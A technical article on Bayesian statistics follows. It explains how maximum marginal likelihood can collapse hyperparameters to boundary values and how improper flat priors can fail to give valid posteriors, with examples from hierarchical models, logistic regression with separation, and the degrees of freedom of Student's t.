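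Plugging in the best-fitting hyperparameters can make an analyst certain of a coin's bias after only ten tosses. Suppose the analyst sees 7 heads and chooses the Beta(a, b) prior by maximum marginal likelihood. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) proves that for any single count other than all heads or all tails, no finite a and b maximize the marginal likelihood. Here it keeps rising as a and b grow with a/(a + b) = 0.7, and it approaches 0.267, the probability of the data when the chance of heads is exactly 0.7. The flat prior gives only 1/11, or 0.091. In the limit, the prior and the posterior are both a spike at 0.7.

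### Estimates on the boundary

The estimated spread between groups is often exactly zero. Suppose the estimates for J groups all have standard error s. The maximum marginal likelihood estimate of τ² is then the average squared deviation of the group estimates from their mean, minus s², or zero if that difference is negative. The probability that it is zero can be calculated from a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

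| Number of groups | True spread is 0 | True spread is half the standard error | True spread equals the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 53% |
| 8 | 67% | 51% | 22% |
| 30 | 59% | 27% | 2% |

With eight groups, if the true spread is half the standard error, the estimated spread is zero about half the time. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, observe that zero estimates are common, especially with few groups. Gelman (2011), who worked on the same project, explains that a zero estimate usually doesn't mean the variance is close to zero, but that the marginal likelihood contains little information about it. He doesn't want to report that the unexplained variation is exactly zero.

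Chung and colleagues multiply the marginal likelihood by a gamma density with shape 2 and a rate close to zero, which in the limit amounts to multiplying by τ. The product is zero at τ = 0, so it can't peak there. Near zero, a marginal likelihood that peaks at the boundary often looks like exp(−τ²/2c²) for some c, and τ times this curve peaks at τ = c. The log marginal likelihood is ½ below its maximum there, the usual drop one standard error from the peak, so the penalised estimate stays consistent with the data.

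In the eight schools example, the penalty moves the peak of the curve in the table from 0 to about 7.5 points, where the log marginal likelihood is 0.52 below its maximum. (Estimating μ by maximisation too, instead of averaging it out, gives about 6.4.) Plugging in 7.5 gives an estimated effect of 12.0, with a standard deviation of 7.8, for the school with a measured effect of 28, and an estimated effect of 4.3 for the school with a measured effect of −1. These are close to the fully averaged results, so the better point estimate corrects most of the error here.

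The penalty is a prior on τ with density proportional to τ, which is the flat prior on the variance τ² expressed on the scale of τ. The same flat prior can thus give the boundary estimate when the mode is taken over τ², and the penalized estimate that avoids the boundary when the mode is taken over τ.

Chung and colleagues find that their default method estimates the model's parameters and standard errors better than ordinary maximum likelihood or its restricted version, which corrects for having estimated the mean. The penalised estimate converges to the maximum likelihood estimate as the number of groups increases. They also say it approximates the posterior median under a noninformative prior well. The approximation is rough in the eight schools example, where the posterior median of τ is 5.2 under a flat prior on τ. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025)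 similarly adds a mild prior on a variance because direct maximisation may return zero.

### All of the variables or none

The boundary problem is sharper when the hyperparameter is the share of candidate variables that belong in a regression. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (Scott and Berger, 2010) studies a prior in which each of m variables is relevant with the same unknown probability p, so a model with a particular set of k variables has prior probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

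The marginal likelihood of p is an average of the marginal likelihoods of all the models, weighted by their prior probabilities given p. An average can't exceed its largest member, and it equals that member only if all the weight falls on it. Only the model with no variables, at p = 0, and the model with every variable, at p = 1, can receive all the weight. So if the empty model has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a small margin, the estimate of p is exactly 0 and the analyst assigns the empty model a posterior probability of 1. Likewise, if the full model has the highest marginal likelihood, the estimate of p is exactly 1 and the full model gets a posterior probability of 1.

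In the simplest case, with one candidate variable, the marginal likelihood is a straight line in p, the prior probability of including the variable. Its maximum is therefore at p = 0 or p = 1, unless the line is flat. Suppose the data are 1.1 times as probable without the variable as with it. Maximum marginal likelihood sets p to 0 and excludes the variable with certainty, whereas averaging over a uniform prior on p gives the empty model a posterior probability of 52%.

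To measure how often the collapse occurs, Scott and Berger simulated 75,000 data sets with 14 candidate variables at each of four sample sizes, drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1. The estimate of p was exactly 0 or 1 in 16% of cases with 16 observations and in almost 15% with 60, so more data barely reduced the rate. When they drew p from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, almost half the estimates were exactly 0 or 1. The empty or full model is often the true one in such cases, but certainty about it is still unjustified.

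The obvious way to be neutral is to give every model the same prior probability, which sets p, the prior probability that each variable is relevant, to ½. With 30 candidate variables, the expected number of relevant ones is then 15, with a standard deviation of about 3, and p stays at ½ however many variables the analyst tests. Scott and Berger simulated 10 relevant variables alongside a growing number of irrelevant ones and counted the irrelevant variables whose posterior probability of being relevant was above ½.

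| Irrelevant variables tested | False positives, all models equally probable | False positives, flat prior on p, averaged | False positives, p by maximum marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A flat prior on p also gives each variable a ½ prior probability of being relevant, but it spreads its weight evenly over model sizes. With 30 candidates, it favours the empty model over any particular one-variable model by 30 to 1. The two priors both look uniform but behave very differently. The flat prior on p does well as long as the analyst averages over p.

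Averaging over p and plugging in an estimate of it also give different results when the estimate does not collapse. In a study of economic growth in 30 countries with 22 candidate variables, the two methods' posterior probabilities of inclusion often differed by 10 percentage points or more. Keeping the variables with a probability above ½ would leave four after averaging and two after plugging in. In another simulation, with p fixed at 0.1, the plug-in results were closer on average to those obtained with the true p, with a mean distance of 0.36 against 0.40 for averaging. Averaging had the smaller median distance, 0.27 against 0.30.

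### The ridge in Gaussian processes

A marginal likelihood can also be nearly constant along a curve of hyperparameter values. This happens in Gaussian processes, which put a prior on an unknown function, such as temperature along a road, by treating its values at any set of points as jointly normal. A common choice gives the values at two points a distance d apart the covariance σ² exp(−d/ρ). The variance σ² controls how far the function strays from its mean, and the range ρ controls how quickly the correlation between its values falls with distance.

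Over a short distance d, the function's change has a variance of approximately 2σ²d/ρ. Closely spaced measurements provide many such changes, so the ratio σ²/ρ is easy to estimate. Estimating σ² and ρ separately requires seeing the function move far from its mean and return several times, which it can't do in a region that is short compared with ρ.

Suppose σ² = 1 and ρ = 1, and an analyst measures the function without error at 101 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Raising σ² to 10 with ρ fixed lowers the log marginal likelihood by 71 on average, so the likelihood falls by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Raising both to 10 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 0.9, a factor of about 2.5 in the likelihood. Adding more points between 0 and 1 makes the first drop grow without limit and leaves the second almost unchanged.

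Hao Zhang proved the general result in 2004 for the Matérn family, which adds a parameter ν for the function's smoothness. If ν is known and measurements become ever denser in a fixed region of at most three dimensions, no method can recover σ² and ρ separately. The data do determine σ²/ρ²ᵛ, which is σ²/ρ for the exponential covariance above, where ν = ½.

The highest point on such a ridge may be far from the true range, and plugging it in hides how weakly the data constrain the position along the ridge. A flat prior on ρ doesn't help much, because it favours large values and the likelihood falls too slowly along the ridge to correct for this. Zhang also showed that predictions between the measured points become the same for all parameter values that share the correct ratio. Any reasonable point on the ridge is therefore good enough for filling in the gaps, but not for interpreting ρ as the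 distance over which temperatures are related.

### Agreement with full Bayes in large samples

Analysts often defend plugging in the maximising hyperparameter value as an approximation to full Bayes, which averages over the hyperparameters. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, worked out when this is right for models with a fixed number of parameters. With many observations, the likelihood is a narrow spike near the true value θ₀. Averaging it over the prior gives roughly the prior density at θ₀ times the area under the spike, which doesn't depend on the hyperparameter. The maximiser therefore approaches the hyperparameter value that gives θ₀ the highest prior density.

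The result depends on whether that density has an upper limit. If the prior is normal, with its standard deviation fixed at 1 and its mean estimated, the density at θ₀ can't exceed 0.40. The estimated mean then converges to θ₀, and under regularity conditions the posterior merges with the full Bayes posterior from any smooth prior. If the standard deviation is also estimated, the density at θ₀ grows without limit as the prior narrows around it. The estimated prior collapses to a point, as it did for the coin, and the result doesn't match full Bayes however much data there is. Petrone and colleagues advise against maximising over scale hyperparameters unless the analyst wants strong shrinkage. They believe the collapse in Scott and Berger's regressions has the same cause.

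Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, study problems with very many or infinitely many parameters, such as estimating an entire curve. Under mild conditions on the hyperprior, the plug-in and full Bayes posteriors concentrate around the truth at the same rate. Posteriors that concentrate at the same rate can still have different shapes, and Rousseau and Szabo leave open whether these two converge to each other.

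Rizzelli and colleagues extended the fixed-parameter results to priors that collapse for only some parameters, as in a regression where each coefficient has its own normal prior with mean zero and its own estimated variance. The estimated variance goes to zero if the true coefficient is zero and otherwise approaches the square of the coefficient. When nothing collapses, the plug-in posterior is closer than the usual normal approximation to the posterior from the best prior in the family, meaning the one most concentrated on the truth. This gives some support to the common belief that estimating a hyperparameter is better than guessing it, although no one could have chosen that best prior in advance.

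They also compare the method with a flat default in mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several clusters. In a simulation with 400 observations, two true clusters and room for ten, a uniform prior on the cluster weights corresponds to a hyperparameter of 1 and strongly favours too many clusters. Maximum marginal likelihood gave an estimate of 0.63, which favours fewer clusters. A value of about 0.02 would have made two clusters the most probable number before seeing the data. The estimate moves towards zero as the sample grows, but extremely slowly.

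The two methods can disagree even when there are many groups. Scott and Berger analyse m groups with one observation each, where the noise and the spread between groups both have variance 1 and only the common mean is unknown. For a single group, plugging in the estimated mean gives a posterior variance of ½, and averaging over a flat prior on the mean gives ½ + 1/(2m), so the difference vanishes as m grows. But an error in the estimated mean affects every group, and the plug-in posterior ignores this by treating the groups as independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, therefore stays at (1 − ln 2)/2, or about 0.15, between the joint posteriors for all m effects, however many groups there are. An analyst estimating the effect in one of many schools can ignore this, but the plug-in interval for the total effect over all the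 schools would be too narrow.

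## Flat priors that leave no valid posterior

An analyst who averages over a hyperparameter instead of plugging in one value needs a posterior to average over, and an improper prior doesn't always provide one. The test is whether the denominator of Bayes' theorem is finite:

$$\int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta < \infty$$

If the integral is infinite, the posterior is improper.

With a flat prior, the integral that normalizes the posterior is the area under the likelihood. In common models the likelihood is well behaved in the middle of the range, so whether the area is finite depends on the edges. As θ grows, the area is infinite if the likelihood levels off above zero or falls like 1/θ, but finite if it falls like 1/θ². Near zero, the area can be infinite if the likelihood rises too steeply. Between 0 and 1, for example, the area under 1/θ is infinite, while the area under 1/√θ is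 finite.

### A standard deviation from one or two observations

The blog post *Improper Priors* (2016) works through a very small example. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation σ, and the prior on σ is flat. If the first observation is 6, the likelihood is

$$p(6 \mid \sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-18/\sigma^{2}}$$

Near σ = 0, the exponential pushes the curve to zero. For large σ, the exponential is close to 1, leaving a tail proportional to 1/σ. The area under the curve between 1,000 and 10,000 is about the same as the area between 10,000 and 100,000, and each further tenfold range adds about the same again. The total area is therefore infinite and there is no posterior, even though the curve has a clear peak at σ = 6 that an optimiser would return.

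A second observation of 42 multiplies the likelihood by another factor with a 1/σ tail. The product, e^(−900/σ²)/(2πσ²), has area 1/(120√π), or about 0.0047, so the posterior is proper. It is still very wide, with a mode of 30, a median of 63 and a 3% chance that σ exceeds 1,000. Its mean is infinite, because multiplying the posterior's 1/σ² tail by σ gives a 1/σ tail, which has infinite area.

The number of observations needed for a valid posterior depends on the scale on which the prior is flat. A flat prior on ln σ adds a factor of 1/σ, so one observation is enough, provided it isn't exactly 0. A flat prior on σ² adds a factor of σ, so three are needed. If the mean is also unknown and has a flat prior, averaging over it cancels one factor of 1/σ, and each of these numbers rises by one.

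### Successes without failures

For some data sets, more observations of the same kind never help. Under Jaynes's prior for a chance, which is flat on the log odds η, an unbroken run of successes is one of them. Its likelihood, (e^η/(1 + e^η))ⁿ for n successes, approaches 1 as η grows, so the area is infinite whether n is 10 or 10,000. A single failure adds a factor that falls like e^(−η), which makes the area finite. (The likelihood for the degrees of freedom of Student's t distribution can level off in the same way.)

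The same problem occurs in logistic regression when the predictors perfectly separate the successes from the failures. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a study in which every infected person is older than 25 and every uninfected person is younger. Let the log odds of infection be β(age − 25). Increasing β raises the probability of every observed outcome, so the likelihood approaches 1 and the maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite. The separation is called quasicomplete if the study also includes two people aged exactly 25, one infected and one not. Each of these two outcomes has probability ½ whatever β is, so the likelihood approaches ¼. In both cases the area under the likelihood is infinite, so a flat prior on β gives no valid posterior.

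Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, proved that in logistic and probit models of choices among several options, a constant prior gives a proper posterior exactly when a finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. *Modelling Heterogeneity Using Bayesian Structured Sparsity* (2021) restates the theorem. Both conditions require the groups to overlap, so an analyst who uses maximum likelihood to avoid priors gets no usable answer from separated data either.

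Separation can happen in large samples with few predictors. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) predicted Republican votes for US president from sex, race and income, using a separate survey for each election. In the 1964 survey, none of the Black respondents supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the estimated coefficient for race was minus infinity. The standard fitting function in R still returned a finite number, which depended on how many steps the function ran before stopping.

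### A default prior for separated data

Many analysts deal with separation by dropping the predictor that causes it, which tends to remove the strongest predictors from the model. Gelman and colleagues proposed a proper default prior instead. They first shift every input to have mean 0 and rescale the numerical ones to a standard deviation of 0.5. Each coefficient then gets a Cauchy prior centred on 0 with scale 2.5, and the intercept gets one with scale 10.

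The scale reflects the observation that typical changes in an input rarely shift the log odds by 5, which would move a probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The Cauchy prior puts 70% of its probability on coefficients between −5 and 5. Its heavy tails leave 16% for coefficients beyond 10 in either direction, because Gelman and colleagues wanted to allow an occasional very large effect.

In the election surveys, the prior stabilised the 1964 coefficient and barely changed the other years. It made a large difference in an experiment that tested four doses of a toxin on 20 animals, even though a finite maximum likelihood estimate existed. The coefficient of dose fell from 10.2, with a standard error of 6.4, to 5.4, with a standard error of 2.2. Gelman and colleagues also compared priors by their predictions on 45 public data sets. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 did best on average, while maximum likelihood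 predicted too poorly to fit on their graph. They still recommended a scale of 2.5, because they held that a default should contain less information than the analyst has.

One objection is that a method that always returns an answer hides that the data can't identify the coefficient. Defenders of the method reply that anyone can also fit the model by maximum likelihood to check for this, and that dropping the predictor loses the information that separation provides. This is a good reason to keep the predictor, but the size of its coefficient then depends heavily on the prior.

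Ghosh and colleagues found that the Cauchy prior can be too weak here. Where the likelihood levels off, the posterior's tail falls at the same rate as the prior's, 1/β², so the posterior is proper but may have no mean. They proved that a coefficient's posterior mean exists exactly when its predictor can't separate the outcomes on its own, without an intercept. Suppose 50 of 100 people have some trait, and the outcome occurs in all 50 of them and in half of the others. The coefficient has no posterior mean if the trait is coded as 0 or 1, but it has one if the trait is coded as −½ or ½, as the centring step requires.

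Even when the posterior mean exists, it can be implausibly large. In a set of heart scans with quasicomplete separation, the posterior mean of one coefficient was 10.0 under a Cauchy prior and 2.7 under a normal prior, and the normal prior gave slightly better predictions. On a diabetes data set without separation, the choice of prior made practically no difference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors when the data are separated.

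### The spread between groups

A flat prior on the logarithm of a standard deviation is usually safe for measurement noise but fails for the spread τ between groups, as in the eight schools. If measurements differ, their noise can't be zero, so the likelihood goes to 0 as σ does. But the spread between groups could be zero whatever the estimates are, because noise alone could have produced their differences. Gelman (2004) points out in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the marginal likelihood therefore stays above zero as τ approaches 0. A flat prior on ln τ has density 1/τ, which has an infinite integral near 0, so the posterior is improper for every data set, however many groups there are.

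A flat prior on τ itself causes no problem near zero, so whether the posterior is proper depends only on large values of τ. After averaging over the common mean, the marginal likelihood falls like 1/τᴶ⁻¹ for J groups, so its integral is finite if J is at least 3. A flat prior on τ² needs at least 4 groups for a proper posterior. With one or two groups, the flat prior on τ puts all the weight on an infinite spread, and the groups share no information. Gelman finds it awkward that this is settled before anyone sees the data.

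Meeting the minimum for a valid posterior doesn't guarantee a sensible one. Gelman refitted the coaching model to only the first three schools. The flat prior on τ gives a 14% posterior probability that the spread exceeds 100 points, although he considers 100 a realistic upper limit. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 25, which falls gently over the plausible range, cuts this to 0.6%. With all eight schools the flat prior works well, and he recommends it as a starting point when there are at least about five groups.

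A popular alternative was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on the variance, with ε set to something like 0.001. The examples supplied with BUGS used it, and users thought of it as vague. In terms of τ its density is proportional to

$$\tau^{-2\varepsilon-1}\,e^{-\varepsilon/\tau^{2}}$$

For small ε, this prior is almost exactly 1/τ, the prior that leaves no posterior, except that the exponential cuts it off when τ falls below roughly √ε. The prior is proper only because of that cut-off, and ε determines where it lies. For the eight schools, the posterior median of τ is about 0.6 points when ε is 0.001 and 0.2 points when ε is 0.00001, compared with 5.2 under the flat prior on τ. Gelman notes that with ε = 1 the posterior for τ closely follows the prior, so that version isn't vague either.

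### Simulating from a posterior that doesn't exist

Analysts rarely calculate the integral in a large model. They simulate draws from the posterior, often with the Gibbs sampler, which updates one parameter at a time from its distribution given the data and the current values of the others. These conditional distributions can all be proper even when the joint distribution isn't. *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (Hobert and Casella, 1996) discusses the function e^(−xy) for positive x and y. For any fixed y it gives an exponential distribution for x, and vice versa, but its integral over both variables is infinite. A program can therefore run the sampler indefinitely without reporting an error.

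To test what a user would see, they simulated five observations in each of seven groups and put flat priors on the mean and on the logarithms of both standard deviations, which made the posterior improper. After 15,000 steps without any sign of trouble, they collected 1,000 more draws of each variance, and the histograms looked reasonable.

The infinite mass lies near a between-group variance of zero, and a long enough run will reach that region. When Hobert and Casella started the between-group variance at 10⁻⁵⁰, it had fallen to about 10⁻¹²² after 20,000 steps. After a million steps, all the parameters were back at ordinary values. They show that the probability of finding such a chain in any bounded region around its starting point shrinks to zero as the run goes on. Standard convergence checks offer little protection, because they assume that a target distribution exists and test whether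 the chain has reached it.

Several published analyses had made this mistake. In one from 1993 on animal breeding, the researchers knew their posterior was improper but used the sampler anyway and saw nothing wrong in the output. They later recommended flat priors on the variances, which they believed would always give a proper posterior. Hobert and Casella found a counterexample with three groups, one fewer than a flat prior on the variance requires. Their theorem lists the conditions for a proper posterior in this family of models, which an analyst can check without integration. Román and Hobert (2012) showed in *Convergence analysis of the Gibbs sampler for Bayesian general linear mixed models* that a condition only slightly stronger than propriety also ensures that the sampler converges fast enough to give valid standard errors.

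Hobert and Casella suggested proper priors, including inverse-gamma priors with very small parameters, for analysts who would rather not check whether the posterior is proper. These priors make the posterior proper, but Gelman's analysis of the eight schools shows how much the result can depend on those parameters.

### Cutting off the range

The simplest repair is to restrict the flat prior to a finite range, which makes it proper. If the unrestricted posterior is proper and has little mass outside the range, the restriction has little effect. For example, Gelman suggests a uniform prior between 0 and 100 for the spread in the eight schools, and raising the limit to 1,000 would barely change the posterior. If the unrestricted posterior is improper, the choice of bound determines the answer.

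| Flat prior and data | Bounds | Posterior medians |
|---|---|---|
| On σ, one observation of 6 | σ below 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 | 23, 240 or 2,400 |
| On the log odds, 10 successes in 10 trials | Log odds within 10, 100 or 1,000 of zero | 6.4, 51 or 501 |
| On ln τ, the eight schools | τ above 0.1, 0.001 or 0.000001 points | 0.9, 0.09 or 0.003 points |

In the first row, a bound 100 times as high gives a median about 10 times as high. The answer isn't stable over any range of bounds, so an analyst can't argue that the exact bound doesn't matter and would have to defend it as a statement about σ.

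Kass and Wasserman likewise argue that a proper prior that closely imitates a flat one, such as a very wide normal, inherits its practical difficulties. They see impropriety as a warning that the problem is hard, not the cause of the difficulty. In their example, a small set of groups has a marginal likelihood for the spread τ that peaks mildly at zero. A wide normal prior on ln τ gives a proper posterior, but the 95% interval for τ changes with the prior's variance and doesn't stay roughly constant over any range of variances.

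The data are too weak in such cases, but the choice of prior still matters. The eight schools data give no valid posterior under a flat prior on ln τ but a reasonable one under a flat prior on τ, because only the first prior puts infinite weight on a region that the data can't exclude. Some proper priors, such as the half-Cauchy with scale 25, worked because they contained a judgment about plausible sizes of τ.

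An improper posterior can matter little in practice when there are many groups with clear differences between them. The marginal likelihood might then be a billion times lower at τ = 0 than at its peak. A flat prior on ln τ still gives an improper posterior, but truncating the prior at any lower bound on τ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ leaves less than one part in 100,000 of the probability near zero, so the interval for τ is practically the same for all these bounds. Kass and Wasserman call impropriety in this situation "a mere technicality". Hobert and Casella accept that a sampler started near a well-defined peak may approximate the truncated posterior, though the chain could still fall towards zero at any step.

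An analyst with a moderate number of groups may not know which situation applies, and Kass and Wasserman found no simple procedure for deciding. They conclude that the only completely reliable way to learn how an informative prior would change the results is to fit the model with one. Comparing two default priors is only an indirect check.

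## The degrees of freedom of Student's t distribution

Student's t distribution is the usual replacement for the normal distribution when data contain outliers. It is a bell-shaped curve with centre μ, scale σ and degrees of freedom ν, which can be any positive number and sets how heavy the tails are. A flat prior on all positive values of ν never gives a valid posterior, because for every data set the likelihood levels off above zero as ν grows.

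The t distribution with ν = 1 is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. The variance is finite only when ν > 2, and the t distribution approaches the normal distribution as ν grows.

| Degrees of freedom | Chance that an observation lies more than 4 scale units from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 1 in 62 |
| 30 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 100 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Infinite (normal) | 1 in 16,000 |

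The tails of Student's t distribution change most when ν is small. Raising ν from 1 to 4 makes a distant observation about ten times rarer, while raising it from 100 to infinity only halves its frequency.

A small ν limits the influence of outliers but makes estimates less precise if the errors are really normal. In *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, Gagnon and Hayashi (2023) simulated 20 points around a straight line and examined the limit as one of them moves infinitely far away. With ν fixed at 4, the slope's posterior standard deviation approached 0.045, compared with 0.038 when they dropped the point. With ν fixed at 10, it approached 0.072, compared with 0.040. They conclude that values around 4 are generally suitable. Learning ν from the data instead requires a prior for it.

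### The plateau in the likelihood

Write zᵢ for the distance of observation i from the centre, in units of σ. With the centre and scale fixed, the likelihood for ν is

$$L(\nu) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\sigma\sqrt{\nu\pi}\;\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)}\left(1+\frac{z_i^{2}}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. As ν grows, the last factor tends to exp(−zᵢ²/2) and the fraction in front of it tends to 1/(σ√(2π)). Each term turns into a normal density, so L(ν) tends to the normal likelihood, which is a positive number, and the area under the curve is infinite.

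The problem remains when the other parameters are also estimated. *Objective Bayesian Analysis for the Student-t Linear Regression* (He, Sun and He, 2021) averages the likelihood over the regression coefficients and the scale, using a standard prior, and finds that the result also stays at a constant order as ν goes to infinity. *A simulation study to compare reference and other priors* (van der Merwe, von Maltitz and colleagues) concludes that the uniform prior "can therefore not be used".

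The height of the plateau relative to the rest of the curve depends on the data. For large ν,

$$\ln L(\nu) - \ln L(\infty) \approx \frac{1}{4\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i^{4} - 2z_i^{2} - 1\right)$$

The log likelihood is therefore nearly linear in 1/ν close to the normal model. If the data include enough observations far from the center, the sum is positive and the log likelihood decreases toward its plateau as ν grows.

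How strongly the data favor a t distribution over a normal one depends on ν and the sample size. If ν is 5, each observation adds an average of 0.047 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the closest normal distribution. The ratio reaches 3 after about 23 observations and about 10²⁰ after 1,000, which is high enough that truncating a flat prior on ν at a million would do no harm. If ν is 20, the average gain is only 0.002 per observation, so the ratio takes about 530 observations to reach 3 and is typically about 8 after 1,000.

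### Truncation and the reciprocal scale

Suppose the likelihood is three times its plateau value for every ν below 30 and equals its plateau value above 30. This is a simplification, but 530 observations from a distribution with ν = 20 would give about as much evidence.

With a flat prior between 0 and 100, the area under the likelihood is 3 × 30 = 90 below ν = 30 and 70 above it, so the posterior probability that ν is below 30 is 90/160, or 56%. If the prior extends to 1,000, the second area grows to 970 and the probability falls to 90/1,060, or about 8%. It approaches 0 as the upper bound increases. An analyst who picks a huge bound to avoid influencing the result will be nearly certain that the data are close to normal, even though the likelihood is three times as high for heavier tails.

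A flat prior on 1/ν, with ν at least 1, gives the opposite answer. The value of 1/ν runs from 0 to 1, and values of ν below 30 fill 29/30 of that range. The areas under the likelihood are 3 × 29/30 for ν below 30 and 1/30 for ν above it, so the posterior probability that ν is below 30 is 99%.

| Flat prior on | Prior probability that ν is below 2 | Prior probability that ν is above 30 | Posterior probability that ν is below 30 |
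|---|---|---|---|
| ν, from 0 to 100 | 2% | 70% | 56% |
| ν, from 0 to 1,000 | 0.2% | 97% | 8% |
| 1/ν, with ν at least 1 | 50% | 3% | 99% |

The first two priors strongly favor nearly normal data. The third gives a 50% probability that the variance is infinite, which few people who study blood pressure, for example, would accept.

Researchers have used uniform priors on the degrees of freedom, ν, with different limits. Martins and Rue (2013), in *Prior for flexibility parameters*, cite a 2004 paper by Jacquier and colleagues with a uniform prior up to 40 and a worked example for the OpenBUGS program with one from 2 to 100. They calculate that the OpenBUGS prior puts only 28.6% of its mass between 2 and 30, and that raising its upper limit to 200 cuts this to 14.1%. A 2008 objection, which He and colleagues repeat, is that the estimate of ν is sensitive to the chosen limits.

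Villa and Rubio (2017), in *Objective priors for the number of degrees of freedom*, list a 1977 prior by Relles and Rogers that is proportional to 1/ν² for ν ≥ 1, which makes it flat on 1/ν. The R package bsvars, which fits models of several economic series that move together, uses a similar prior. *Fast and Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2024) gives it as 1/(ν − 1)² for ν > 2, which is flat on 1/(ν − 1) and puts half its mass on ν between 2 and 3.

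### An unbounded likelihood near zero

The likelihood can also go wrong at the other end of the range, when the analyst estimates the centre and scale together with ν. Take 20 different observations and set the centre exactly equal to one of them. Then let the scale σ shrink to zero. The density of the matched observation grows like 1/σ. The density of each of the other 19 shrinks, but only like σ to the power ν, because the tails are so heavy. The product behaves like

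$$\sigma^{19\nu - 1}$$

which grows without limit if ν is below 1/19. In a regression with p coefficients, the fitted surface can pass through p of the n points, and the likelihood is then unbounded for ν below p/(n − p).

Fernández and Steel call global maximisation of this likelihood "a vacuous exercise" in *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models* (1997 working paper, journal article 1999). The econometrician Giles explains on his blog that, in practice, an optimiser will generally find only a local maximum, whereas the large-sample theory supporting maximum likelihood assumes a global one.

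Averaging over the other parameters usually removes the problem, because the spikes are very tall but so narrow that they contain little area. According to He and colleagues, if the prior on σ is proportional to 1/σ and n is greater than p + 1, the averaged likelihood for ν approaches zero as ν approaches zero.

Rounded data are an exception. If ten of 100 measurements have exactly the same recorded value, a curve centred there fits all ten at once. The area under the spike is then infinite for any ν below 9/90 = 0.1, so a prior that allows such values gives no valid posterior. Fernández and Steel warn of this problem and avoid it by treating each recorded value as an interval that contains the true measurement.

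### Exponential and gamma priors

John Geweke proposed an exponential prior for ν in 1993, partly because it made the computations easy. The prior is proper, and its tail falls fast enough to make the likelihood's plateau at large ν harmless, but the analyst has to choose its rate, and that choice can determine the result.

Martins and Rue show how strongly the prior on ν can affect the posterior in a small sample. They simulated 50 observations from a regression, with either normal errors or t errors with ν = 5, and fitted both kinds of data under two exponential priors on ν > 2. Under the prior with mean 7, the posterior median of ν was 17 for the normal data and 16 for the t data, so the kind of data made almost no difference. Under the prior with mean 102, the medians were 113 and 74. With 1,000 observations and ν = 5, the data outweighed the prior.

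The gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 0.1, the brms default, has mean 20, peaks at 10 and puts 80% of its mass below 30. Aki Vehtari recommends it as an easy default in *Do we have any recommendations for priors for student_t's degrees of freedom*, a post on Gelman's blog, and credits it to a 2010 paper by Juárez and Steel. He reports that they found little difference between this prior and a Jeffreys prior. Van der Merwe and colleagues attribute a different gamma prior, with shape 1 and rate 1/100, to the same paper.

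Commenters on the post disagree about which values of ν should get weight. One prefers a gamma prior with shape 1, because he considers it very important to allow ν below 1 and unnecessary to allow values above 30 or 50. Gelman replies that he has never heard of anyone using a t distribution with ν below 1. Another commenter uses an exponential prior on ν − 1 with mean 29, which he says gives about equal weight to heavy-tailed and nearly normal distributions. A third, Javier Rubio, describes a prior he developed with Steel that is flat on a bounded measure of how heavy the tails are.

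### Penalised complexity priors

Daniel Simpson, another commenter, objects to the tail of the gamma prior. He and his colleagues prove in *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) that any continuous prior on ν above 2 with a finite mean has zero density at the normal model when it is rewritten as a prior on the t distribution's distance from the normal. They say such a prior overfits because it pushes the analysis towards heavy tails even if the data are normal.

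The distance d is the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the t distribution, rescaled to have variance 1, and the standard normal distribution. According to Martins and Rue, d is about 0.05 at ν = 25, so telling this t distribution from a normal is about as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.05 standard deviations. For large ν, d is approximately 1.2/ν. By the change-of-variables rule, the density on d near zero is then

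$$p(d) \approx p(\nu)\,\frac{\nu^{2}}{1.2}$$

A prior's density in 1/ν stays above zero at the normal model, where ν goes to infinity, only if p(ν) falls no faster than 1/ν², and a prior with such a tail has an infinite mean. Exponential and gamma priors fall much faster, so their density in 1/ν is zero at the normal model. The same is true of a truncated flat prior, yet it puts most of its mass on distributions only slightly different from normal, which Martins and Rue call contradictory.

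A penalised complexity prior is placed on d instead, with the normal distribution as the base model. Its density peaks at d = 0 and falls exponentially as d grows. The analyst sets the rate with a statement about tails, such as a 30% chance that ν is below 10. Martins and Rue had published this construction for the t distribution a year earlier. In their experiment with 50 observations, the version with the 30% statement gave a posterior median of 84 for the normal data and 19 for the data with ν = 5, so the posterior responded to the difference. But its 95% interval for the heavy-tailed data, 11 to 36, missed the true value, as did the intervals from both exponential priors.

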